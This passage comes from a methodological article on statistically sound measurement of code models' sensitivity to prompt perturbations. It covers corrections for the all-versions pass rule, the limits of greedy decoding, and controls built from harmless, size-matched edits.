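which equals pass@(s+1) − pass^(s+1). With one altered version this is 2p(1 − p), the ordinary chance that two runs disagree. With four versions, DeepSWE-preview would have an expected Robust Relative of 52.9% − 15.5%, or 37.4%, without any perturbation.

### Correcting the scores

The remedy is to hold the original prompt to the same standard. If five altered versions all have to pass, the right comparison is the chance that five runs of the original all pass:

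corrected drop = (pass^s − Robust Pass) / pass^s.

In the table, five altered versions either have no effect on the invented benchmark or cause the four-point fall from the running example, where the success probability drops by 0.5 on each of 16 problems.

| Score | No effect | Four-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate on altered prompts | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Robust Pass | 51.3% | 47.3% |
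| Robust Drop | 26.8% | 32.5% |
| Corrected drop | 0% | 7.8% |
| Robust Relative | 38.8% | 40.8% |

Most of the 32.5% would occur without any perturbation. The real effect raises Robust Relative by only two points, from a baseline of almost 39%.

Both baselines can come from the same repeated runs of the original prompt, as long as there are at least s + 1 of them. With the original outcomes in an N-by-m array A and one outcome for each altered version in an N-by-s array V, the calculation is

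```
from scipy.special import comb
c = A.sum(axis=1)
m, s = A.shape[1], V.shape[1]
all_pass = (comb(c, s) / comb(m, s)).mean()
corrected = 1 - V.all(axis=1).mean() / all_pass
same = (comb(c, s + 1) + comb(m - c, s + 1)) / comb(m, s + 1)
expected_relative = 1 - same.mean()
```

A bootstrap over problems gives a confidence interval for the corrected drop.

### Finding a version that really is bad

Even a corrected score does not show whether any particular wording is harmful. Suppose an evaluator tests two problems by adding random typos to the prompts. On the first problem, the model has a success probability of 0.8 whichever typo is added. On the second, it always passes with four of the five possible typos and always fails with the fifth. If the evaluator draws five typos at random with replacement and runs each once, the model has a 33% chance of passing all five runs on either problem.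 But only the second problem has a typo that reliably causes failure, which an engineer would want to find. Only repeated runs of the same altered prompt can distinguish the two cases.

Running each version several times reduces the selection problem but does not remove it. Suppose five versions all have a success probability of 0.8 and the evaluator runs each ten times. The lowest-scoring version will pass only about 65% of its runs on average, so the evaluator again needs new runs to estimate its true success probability.

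Weiss and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to translate 50 C files at temperature 0.7 and tested 51 ways of altering the C code without changing its behaviour. They drew 10,000 random sets of 20 perturbations (counting the unchanged code as one of them) and took the lowest, average and highest pass@5 for each file. When the system could repair each translation up to four times, the average was almost identical to that for unaltered code, but the gap between the worst and best cases was wide.

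The unchanged average suggests that the alterations did little harm overall. The gap between the lowest and highest of the 20 results is harder to interpret, because noise would make it large even if nobody altered the code. To find out how much of the gap the alterations caused, one would have to compare it with the gap across 20 batches of runs on the original files.

The choice between worst and best case also depends on how people will use the system. Weiss and colleagues consider the worst case appropriate when nobody can check the output. Their system compiles each translation and compares its behaviour with the original program's, so it can discard failures and keep a version that works.

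### The case for greedy decoding

Most of these difficulties seem to disappear if the model does not sample at random. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding to remove randomness and compare models fairly. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token and is the same as a temperature of 0. Rabbi and colleagues give the same reason, and add that several outputs from one prompt would mainly measure the randomness of decoding, whereas five altered prompts show how sensitive the model is to its input.

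Greedy decoding makes robustness tests easier to interpret and repeat. If decoding is fully deterministic and a model's program passes with one wording but fails with another, the wording must have caused the difference. Other researchers can also repeat the experiment and get nearly the same results, though small rounding differences remain even at temperature 0.

Greedy decoding also takes much less computation. Rabbi and colleagues applied 28 kinds of alteration to each of 164 problems, with five versions of each, in three languages and with six models. That comes to about 413,000 programs with one sample per prompt, and ten samples per prompt would have raised the total to more than four million.

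Greedy results are also the right measure for a product that runs at temperature 0. If a typo makes that product fail, the user sees the failure every time, even if the model came close to a correct answer.

### What one output per prompt leaves open

The objection is that a greedy output doesn't show how likely the model was to succeed. Suppose one token decides whether a program is correct, and there are only two candidates for it. In the table, "chance" is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token at temperature 1.

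| Problem | Chance, original prompt | Chance, altered prompt | Greedy result | Change in success probability when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 51% | 49% | Pass, then fail | −2 points |
| G | 95% | 55% | Pass, then pass | −40 points |

Testing with greedy decoding shows a failure on problem F, where the alteration made almost no difference, and none on problem G, where it did serious damage. The alteration did cause the failure on F, but any other small edit might have caused it too. An evaluator who concludes from F that the model has trouble with this kind of alteration has probably found only a borderline problem.

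ReCode, by Wang and colleagues, replaced spaces with tabs in the code part of the prompt, and CodeGen-6B-mono solved 51.8% of the HumanEval problems both before and after. The Robust Drop was therefore zero, but Robust Relative was 8.5% because the model lost seven problems and gained seven others. Adding a blank line after the docstring also left the pass rate unchanged, with five losses and five gains. We would expect equal numbers if the edits switched borderline problems between passing and failing more or less at random, although greedy outputs alone can't prove that they did.

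The all-versions rule makes such balanced changes look like a loss of robustness, because each extra version gives a borderline problem another chance to fail. When Wang and colleagues tested five versions with blank lines at random positions, CodeGen-6B-mono had a Robust Drop of 24.7%. With a single version that had a blank line at the end of the prompt, the drop was 4.7%. Blank lines in the middle of the code may well be more disruptive, but part of the gap probably comes from requiring five passes instead of one. The drops also grew as the number of versions, s, rose from one to ten. Wang and colleagues describe larger values of s as stronger perturbations, although each prompt is altered no more heavily.

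Greedy decoding also prevents evaluators from correcting for this by rerunning the unchanged prompt. Five greedy runs should give the same program each time, so pass^5 equals pass@1 and the corrected drop equals the uncorrected one. Evaluators need a different baseline, such as five harmless edits of the same prompt.

A less demanding solution is to average the greedy results over many altered versions instead of requiring all of them to pass. The average estimates the share of wordings on which the model succeeds. A few borderline cases then have little effect, and losses and gains can cancel out. The average still doesn't measure how the model performs when its outputs are sampled, which matters for the many products that don't run at temperature 0.

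### ReCode's check with 100 samples

Wang and colleagues tested whether sampling would change their scores. They ran CodeGen-16B-mono on HumanEval at temperature 0.2, with 1, 10 or 100 samples per prompt and one altered version for each kind of alteration. The table shows the Robust Drop.

| Alterations | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 55.3% | 54.5% | 53.3% |
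| Function name | 36.2% | 41.4% | 40.4% |
| Code syntax | 60.9% | 56.8% | 55.2% |
| Code format | 39.1% | 35.0% | 34.4% |

The scores from one sample are within six points of those from 100, and those from ten are within two. So for this model and temperature, a single sample gives a fair estimate of the score over the whole benchmark. The average pass rate on the original prompts was also nearly the same with greedy decoding (30.5%) as with 100 samples (30.6%).

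But the check can't show whether the drops are real, because more samples do not remove the bias of an all-versions rule. With 100 samples per prompt, the calculation forms 100 sets, each with one output per altered prompt, and counts the sets in which every output passes. The extra samples only make the estimate of the same quantity more precise. If the alterations had no effect and each output had a probability p = 0.8 of passing, requiring two passes would give an average score of 64%, whether there was one sample per prompt or a million.

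This check used only one version of each kind of alteration, but the docstring score still appears to combine all ten kinds. If so, all ten outputs have to pass, and the matching control is pass^10 on the unchanged prompt. Wang and colleagues do not report that figure, but 100 samples of each original prompt would be more than enough to calculate it. Most problems give fairly consistent results at temperature 0.2, so the bias may be modest, but without the control we can't tell how much of the 53.3% it explains.

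### When "greedy" results contain random variation

Whether a study used greedy decoding is not always clear. Rabbi and colleagues say they did, but they also list a temperature of 0.2 and note that identical prompts can produce different outputs because the temperature is not zero. This matters because they required all five versions to pass. They also report a more lenient score that requires only three of the five. The table compares the two scores for Magicoder-7B when the alterations changed only the format of the code.

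| Language | Original prompt | All five versions pass | At least three of five pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 86% | 79% | 83% |
| C++ | 61% | 51% | 62% |
| JavaScript | 74% | 67% | 73% |

Under the strict rule, the model seems to lose 9% to 17% of its original score. Under the lenient rule, the change is between a 3% loss and a 2% gain.

The C++ scores suggest that the model was sampling. Each score in the table averages six kinds of format change. In ReCode, five of the six always produce the same text, so the five "versions" of a prompt are identical. If Rabbi and colleagues implemented them the same way, greedy decoding would make all five versions pass or all five fail, and the two rules would give the same score. Only the sixth kind, which adds blank lines at random positions, could differ. To raise the average of all six from 51% to 62%, its score would have to rise by about 66 points,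 from 52% to an impossible 118%. Random variation between runs of identical prompts is a much more likely explanation, and it would account for much of the reported 17% drop.

The lenient rule is also biased. If the model has a 0.8 probability of solving a problem, at least three of five runs pass 94% of the time; at a probability of 0.3, this falls to 16%. The rule therefore overstates the model's success rate on problems it usually solves and can hide a real decline there. The average pass rate over the five versions has neither bias, and an evaluator can compare it directly with the original pass rate.

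## Comparing a perturbation with harmless edits

Suppose an evaluator gives the variables in a prompt misleading names, and the pass rate falls by more than run-to-run variation can explain. The change clearly mattered, but the model may not have failed because the names were misleading. Renaming also changes the prompt's tokens and length, and it may turn a familiar benchmark problem into text the model has never seen. Any of these could lower the success probability, in which case new names as good as the originals would lower it too.

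In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues explain the problem in terms of causal inference. Every edit is a compound treatment, because the feature of interest always comes with incidental changes in wording. They propose adding a *harmless edit* as a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. It changes the prompt about as much as the perturbation does but lacks the feature under study.

### Three comparisons

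An evaluator can then make three comparisons, each stricter than the one before:

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Original prompt against itself, in separate runs | How much results vary when nothing changes |
| Original prompt against a harmless edit | Whether the model is sensitive to edits in general |
| Harmless edit against the perturbation under study | Whether the feature under study does harm of its own |

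The tests in the earlier sections compare a drop in performance with the variation between runs of the same prompt, so they can show only that changing the prompt mattered. To attribute the drop to the specific feature the perturbation targets, the evaluator has to compare the perturbation with a harmless edit.

For pass rates this is simple, because the original cancels out:

(original − perturbed) − (original − harmless) = harmless − perturbed.

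The *excess drop* is the drop in pass rate under a perturbation minus the drop under harmless edits of the same size. Suppose the pass rate is 70% with the original prompts, 68.5% with harmless edits and 66% with misleading names. Misleading names lower the pass rate by 4 points and harmless edits lower it by 1.5, so the excess drop is 2.5 points.

### Paraphrases of matched size

Yang and colleagues began with 919 multiple-choice medical questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the answer. They swapped all the gendered words in one version of each question. As a control, they had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of the tokens. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and on 14.1% after the paraphrase. The difference was not statistically significant (p =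 0.27). Without the control, the 14.9% could have been read as evidence that the model is highly sensitive to gender.

Gender may still have had an effect. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the data are compatible with an excess of three points. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers less often, but it changed slightly more of them after the gender swap than after the paraphrase (7.4% against 6.0%, p = 0.038).

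The size of the control edit matters because paraphrases that alter more of the text change more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. A control edit that alters too little text makes almost any perturbation look harmful, while one that alters too much can hide a real effect.

The size of a perturbation was the number of tokens it inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase whose size was within half a percentage point of the perturbation's. In one 58-token message, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache". GPT-5.2 found a match for 98% of the gender edits, but for only 22% of the edits that changed more than a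 fifth of the tokens. All the failed paraphrases changed too little.

With this control, Yang and colleagues reanalysed MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influence models more than they influence human experts. The benchmark has 100 patient descriptions, with three yes-or-no questions about each. Its four edits swap gender, remove it, add uncertain phrases such as "maybe", or add colourful language. Testing each edit and question on two models with five measures of change gave 120 tests. After a Bonferroni correction, only five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

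Two of the five measures use the probabilities that a model assigns to "yes" and "no". For each description, Yang and colleagues measured how far the perturbation shifted these probabilities and subtracted the shift that the paraphrase caused. They then used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero. This can detect a change, such as from 95% to 85%, that leaves the answer the same. For code, no single token gives the probability of a correct program, but the share of K runs that pass can be used instead.

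Weaker controls made the perturbations look more harmful. One control only added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" before the description. Compared with this control, the uncertain phrases also had significant effects, but the number of tokens they changed was typically more than half the number in the description, far more than the added sentence changed.

Yang and colleagues also compared each perturbation with repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt, using ten answers per prompt. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded the sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 did not differ significantly from the matched paraphrases. They note that the two tests used different statistics, so the change of control may not fully explain why the results differ. Some of the 12 could also be real effects that the stricter test could not detect with only 100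 descriptions.

The method can detect real effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed the smaller model's answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. In a larger experiment with 4,472 biographies, changing a person's gender to female made models slightly less likely to choose "professor" over "nurse". This edit changed the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but the difference was statistically significant.

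All of this evidence concerns medical and social questions with short, fixed answers, not code. An evaluator therefore has to measure how much of a typical drop on a coding benchmark would also appear with harmless edits.

### Comparing texts instead of test results

The method in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* tests whether a perturbation changes what a model writes, whether or not the answers are correct. It works as follows:

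1. Generate k outputs from the original prompt and k from the perturbed one.
2. Convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Calculate the similarity of every pair of original outputs. These values show how much the outputs vary by themselves.
4. Calculate the similarity of every original output to every perturbed output.
5. Measure how far the two sets of similarities differ.
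6. Shuffle the pooled outputs many times, as in the permutation test for pass rates, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for each shuffle. The results form the null distribution.

In one experiment, GPT-4 answered a healthcare question in a role assigned in the prompt. Its answers shifted significantly when the role was a comedian, but not for any of four medical roles.

For code, text similarity can mislead in both directions. A program that sorts a list with a loop looks different from one that calls a built-in function, but both can pass every test. Changing `<` to `<=` barely alters a program's text but may make it fail. Renaming is a particular problem because the new names reappear in the generated program, so the outputs could differ significantly even if the success probability stayed the same. The text-based test is more useful when a task has no automatic tests, or when the question is whether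 a perturbation makes the model choose another approach.

The same paper separates *control* edits, such as a new name for the patient, from *target* edits, such as a cholesterol level that calls for different treatment. A good model responds only to the target edits. A target edit can serve as a check on a code experiment. If the edit changes the requested sort order from ascending to descending, most programs should fail the original tests. If they still pass, either the model is ignoring that part of the prompt or the tests do not check the order.

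### Separating wording from other variation

*Brittlebench* splits the variance in correctness into differences in difficulty between problems, which hold under all wordings, and differences in outcome between wordings of the same problem. The differences between wordings made up roughly half of the total variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

Each wording was run only once, so the variance attributed to wording also includes ordinary variation between runs. The paper therefore treats it as an upper bound, which should be fairly close if decoding is nearly deterministic but can be very loose if the model samples at random. On the invented benchmark, the within-problem variance is 0.10 out of a total of 0.21, so edits with no effect would appear to cause 48% of the variance.

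An appendix to the paper gives the full formula:

total variance = between problems + between wordings of a problem + between runs of a wording.

To estimate all three parts, the evaluator needs at least two runs of each wording. Suppose five wordings of a problem pass 9, 8, 9, 4 and 8 of their ten runs. The sample variance of the five pass rates is 0.043. The variance between runs of the same wording averages 0.164, which contributes 0.164/10, or 0.016, to the variance of the pass rates. That leaves 0.027 for the wording, about 14% of the variation on this problem. With one run per wording, the evaluator would have had to attribute all the variation to the wording.

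*Brittlebench* also reports pass rates on HumanEval for two models:

| Edit to the prompt | Qwen-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Padding with spaces, quotation marks or new lines | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 17.8% | 40.2% |
| Typos, split words and similar changes | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Padding leaves every word intact, so it can serve as a rough harmless edit, although nobody matched its size to that of the other edits. Both models scored about 30 points or more lower with typos and split words than with padding, so general sensitivity to edits can't explain the difference. With the added text, Qwen-32B scored 13 points lower than with padding, while Llama-3.3-70B scored three points higher.

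In one failed program, the model copied the split words as `numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. HumanEval runs the model's completion together with the code in the prompt, so an edit that splits a word in the function's first line would make every completion fail. An evaluator who wants to test the model's reading of the description should edit only the description.

### Whether different edits act alike

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that different kinds of perturbation act much like interchangeable noise. If so, a perturbation would seldom hurt performance more than a harmless edit. They ran nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations that combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures and several kinds of random noise, such as tabs in place of spaces. In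 an analysis of variance, about 70% of the effects were not significant, and the rest explained very little of the variance. The datasets cover classification and question answering, not code generation.

Their detailed results only partly support the conclusion. Phrasing and temperature had no significant effect on any dataset, but the kind of random noise had a significant effect on four of the six. The effect was largest on RewardBench, which tests how well models judge answers. There the kind of noise explained 0.5% of the variance, which means accuracy differed by at least six percentage points between the best and worst kinds. Average accuracy was 73%, so a single outcome has a variance of 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. Half a percent of that is 0.001, which gives a standard deviation of about three points between kinds of noise, and the full range must be at least twice the standard deviation.

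The analysis was also not very sensitive, because it had no term for the individual question. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore counted as noise, as they do in an unpaired comparison.

Results from *Brittlebench* on six multiple-choice benchmarks also suggest that the kind of edit matters. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points with typos and 0.1 with a paraphrase that replaced individual words. GPT-5 lost 9.3 and 4.8 points, respectively. About half of GPT-5's drop with typos could therefore be general sensitivity to edits, but almost none of Claude's. The typos were heavy, with a 50% chance of altering each word, so part of the remaining gap may reflect the size of the edit rather than its kind. Different kinds of mild edits may well have similar effects.

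These figures also show that an evaluator should measure the effect of harmless edits separately for each model. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give another reason. They counted a model as robust on an example if it gave the same answer in all 24 configurations, and accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. Some of the inconsistency was probably ordinary sampling noise, because the configurations included two temperatures. Even so, a model that scores poorly on a benchmark is likely to be more sensitive to any edit than one that scores well.

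Paraphrases written by a language model are not always neutral controls either. Llama 3.1 8B scored about two to three points higher on paraphrased questions than on the originals. The *Brittlebench* paper suggests that the paraphrasing model may standardise the language and make questions easier to answer. A control that raises scores in this way would make the excess drop look larger than it is.

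### When any rewording causes failures

One objection to subtracting the effect of harmless edits is that someone who gets a broken program after rewording a request is no better off if other rewordings would have broken it too. *Brittlebench* takes this view. Its definition of an equivalent prompt depends on the expected answer, because users expect the same output however the model divides the text into tokens.

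The effect of harmless edits is worth reporting as a finding. In the invented example, the model loses 1.5 points when the variables get equally good new names. This loss is also a robustness deficit, but misleading names don't cause it. Replacing misleading names with good ones would recover about 2.5 of the four points lost, and recovering the other 1.5 would need a different remedy, such as training on more varied prompts.

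Some claims can be supported without a comparison with harmless edits. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 54 tasks from real software projects. They ran each agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 randomly rewritten versions, which combined changes such as swapped `if` and `else` branches, redundant conditions and variables renamed to synonyms. The share of solved tasks fell significantly in 6 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, by up to 6.7 points. This supports their conclusion that rewriting code without changing its behaviour can hurt agents, because that conclusion is about the mixture of rewrites as a whole.

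A claim about one type of edit in the mixture would need a control. For example, some of the rewrites added unused code containing words from the bug report, which could lead an agent to the wrong place. To show that those words do harm, an evaluator would compare this edit with one that adds the same amount of unused code in the same place, but without the words.

### A design for renamed variables

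Renaming is a useful example because it is so common. A table in *Auto-SPT* (2025) lists 11 earlier studies of code transformations, and 10 of them renamed variables. To find out whether misleading names do special harm on the invented benchmark, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. In the code part of each prompt, choose the variables to rename.
2. Write ten perturbed versions with misleading names.
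3. Write ten harmless versions that give the same variables suitable new names, with about the same number of changed tokens.
4. Check that every version still describes the same task.
5. Run the original prompt ten times and each altered version once, all in random order. This takes 6,000 runs for 200 problems.
6. For each problem, subtract the share of perturbed runs that passed from the share of harmless runs that passed, and average the differences.

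*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar scale of names. The mildest condition replaced names with similar ones, the next used placeholders such as `var0`, and the harshest took names from an unrelated piece of code. Performance generally fell from the mildest condition to the harshest. Placeholders are a good control for a different question, which is whether a misleading name is worse than one that carries no information.

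Running ten versions once each is better here than running one version ten times, because a single set of names might be unusually easy or hard. If the evaluator draws the versions independently, each outcome reflects both the choice of names and the random choice of tokens, so the paired standard error of the differences from step 6 accounts for both.

The table assumes a within-problem variance of 0.10 in every condition and an effect variance of 0.02 in every comparison.

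| Comparison | Drop | Standard error, new problems | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original to suitable new names | 1.5 points | 1.4 points | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Original to misleading names | 4.0 points | 1.4 points | 2.8 | 0.005 |
| Suitable new names to misleading names | 2.5 points | 1.4 points | 1.8 | 0.08 |

The last row directly tests whether the misleading content is responsible for the drop. It provides weaker evidence for this than the first two rows seem to, where misleading names have a significant effect and suitable ones do not. For these 200 problems alone, the standard error is 1.0 points and the excess drop is significant (p = 0.01). To have 80% power to detect an excess of 2.5 points on new problems, the evaluator would need about 500 problems.

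The failed programs can provide further evidence of why the model failed. Shen and colleagues found that models' outputs often moved toward what the misleading names suggested. If a function that should add up prices has variables named after temperatures, and the model writes code to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, general sensitivity to edits is unlikely to explain the failure.

The harmless versions can also provide the baseline that worst-case scores need under greedy decoding.

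### Checking that edits preserve the task

Published code transformations that are supposed to preserve meaning do not always do so. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) describes a manual check of 39 such transformations from earlier studies, in which 23 of the transformations changed what the code did.

Software can catch many such errors. Shen and colleagues compared the syntax trees of the original and renamed code to confirm that only names had changed. They also excluded names that other code might look up at runtime. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 transformations wherever possible in three software projects, then ran each project's full test suite of about 10,000 to 20,000 tests. Every test gave the same result as before. They acknowledge that this can't rule out a change in behaviour that no test covers. For a benchmark like HumanEval,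 the evaluator can rename the variables in the reference solution in the same way and run the problem's tests on it.

These checks do not show whether the altered prompt is still clear. Suppose a parameter called `timeout_ms` becomes `limit`, and nothing else in the prompt mentions milliseconds. The reference solution still passes because its author knew the unit. A model that assumes seconds will fail, but a good programmer might make the same mistake. The prompt also becomes unclear if the evaluator renames `k` in the code but the description still asks for "the k largest values". Misleading names can also conflict with the description. If a function called `sort_descending` is described as "Return the sorted list", either order is a reasonable reading.

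When an edit makes a prompt unclear enough to change the task, the resulting failure isn't a robustness deficit. If four of the 200 edited prompts become so unclear that the success probability falls from 1 to 0, they alone lower the pass rate by two points, half of the fall in the running example. If the edits meant to be harmless also make prompts unclear, they lower the control's pass rate and can hide real harm from the perturbation.

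People have to check whether an edit has made a question ambiguous, perhaps with help from a model. For *Brittlebench*, three experts judged whether altered questions still contained everything needed to reach the original answer, and GPT-5 applied the same standard to 2,400 cases. GPT-5 found only five failures, including some in which the edit had split a phrase such as "greater than" or removed a small word that linked two quantities. These were multiple-choice questions. Coding prompts may be easier to spoil because their tests can depend on details such as list order or how the code handles empty input.

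Reviewers who have not seen the original prompt can read the altered version and write down the output they expect for several test inputs. If they disagree with each other or with the tests, the evaluator should rewrite the edit or drop the problem from all three conditions. This review must happen before anyone sees the model's results. Reviewing only the prompts the model failed would remove unclear prompts that counted against it and keep equally unclear ones on which it guessed correctly.
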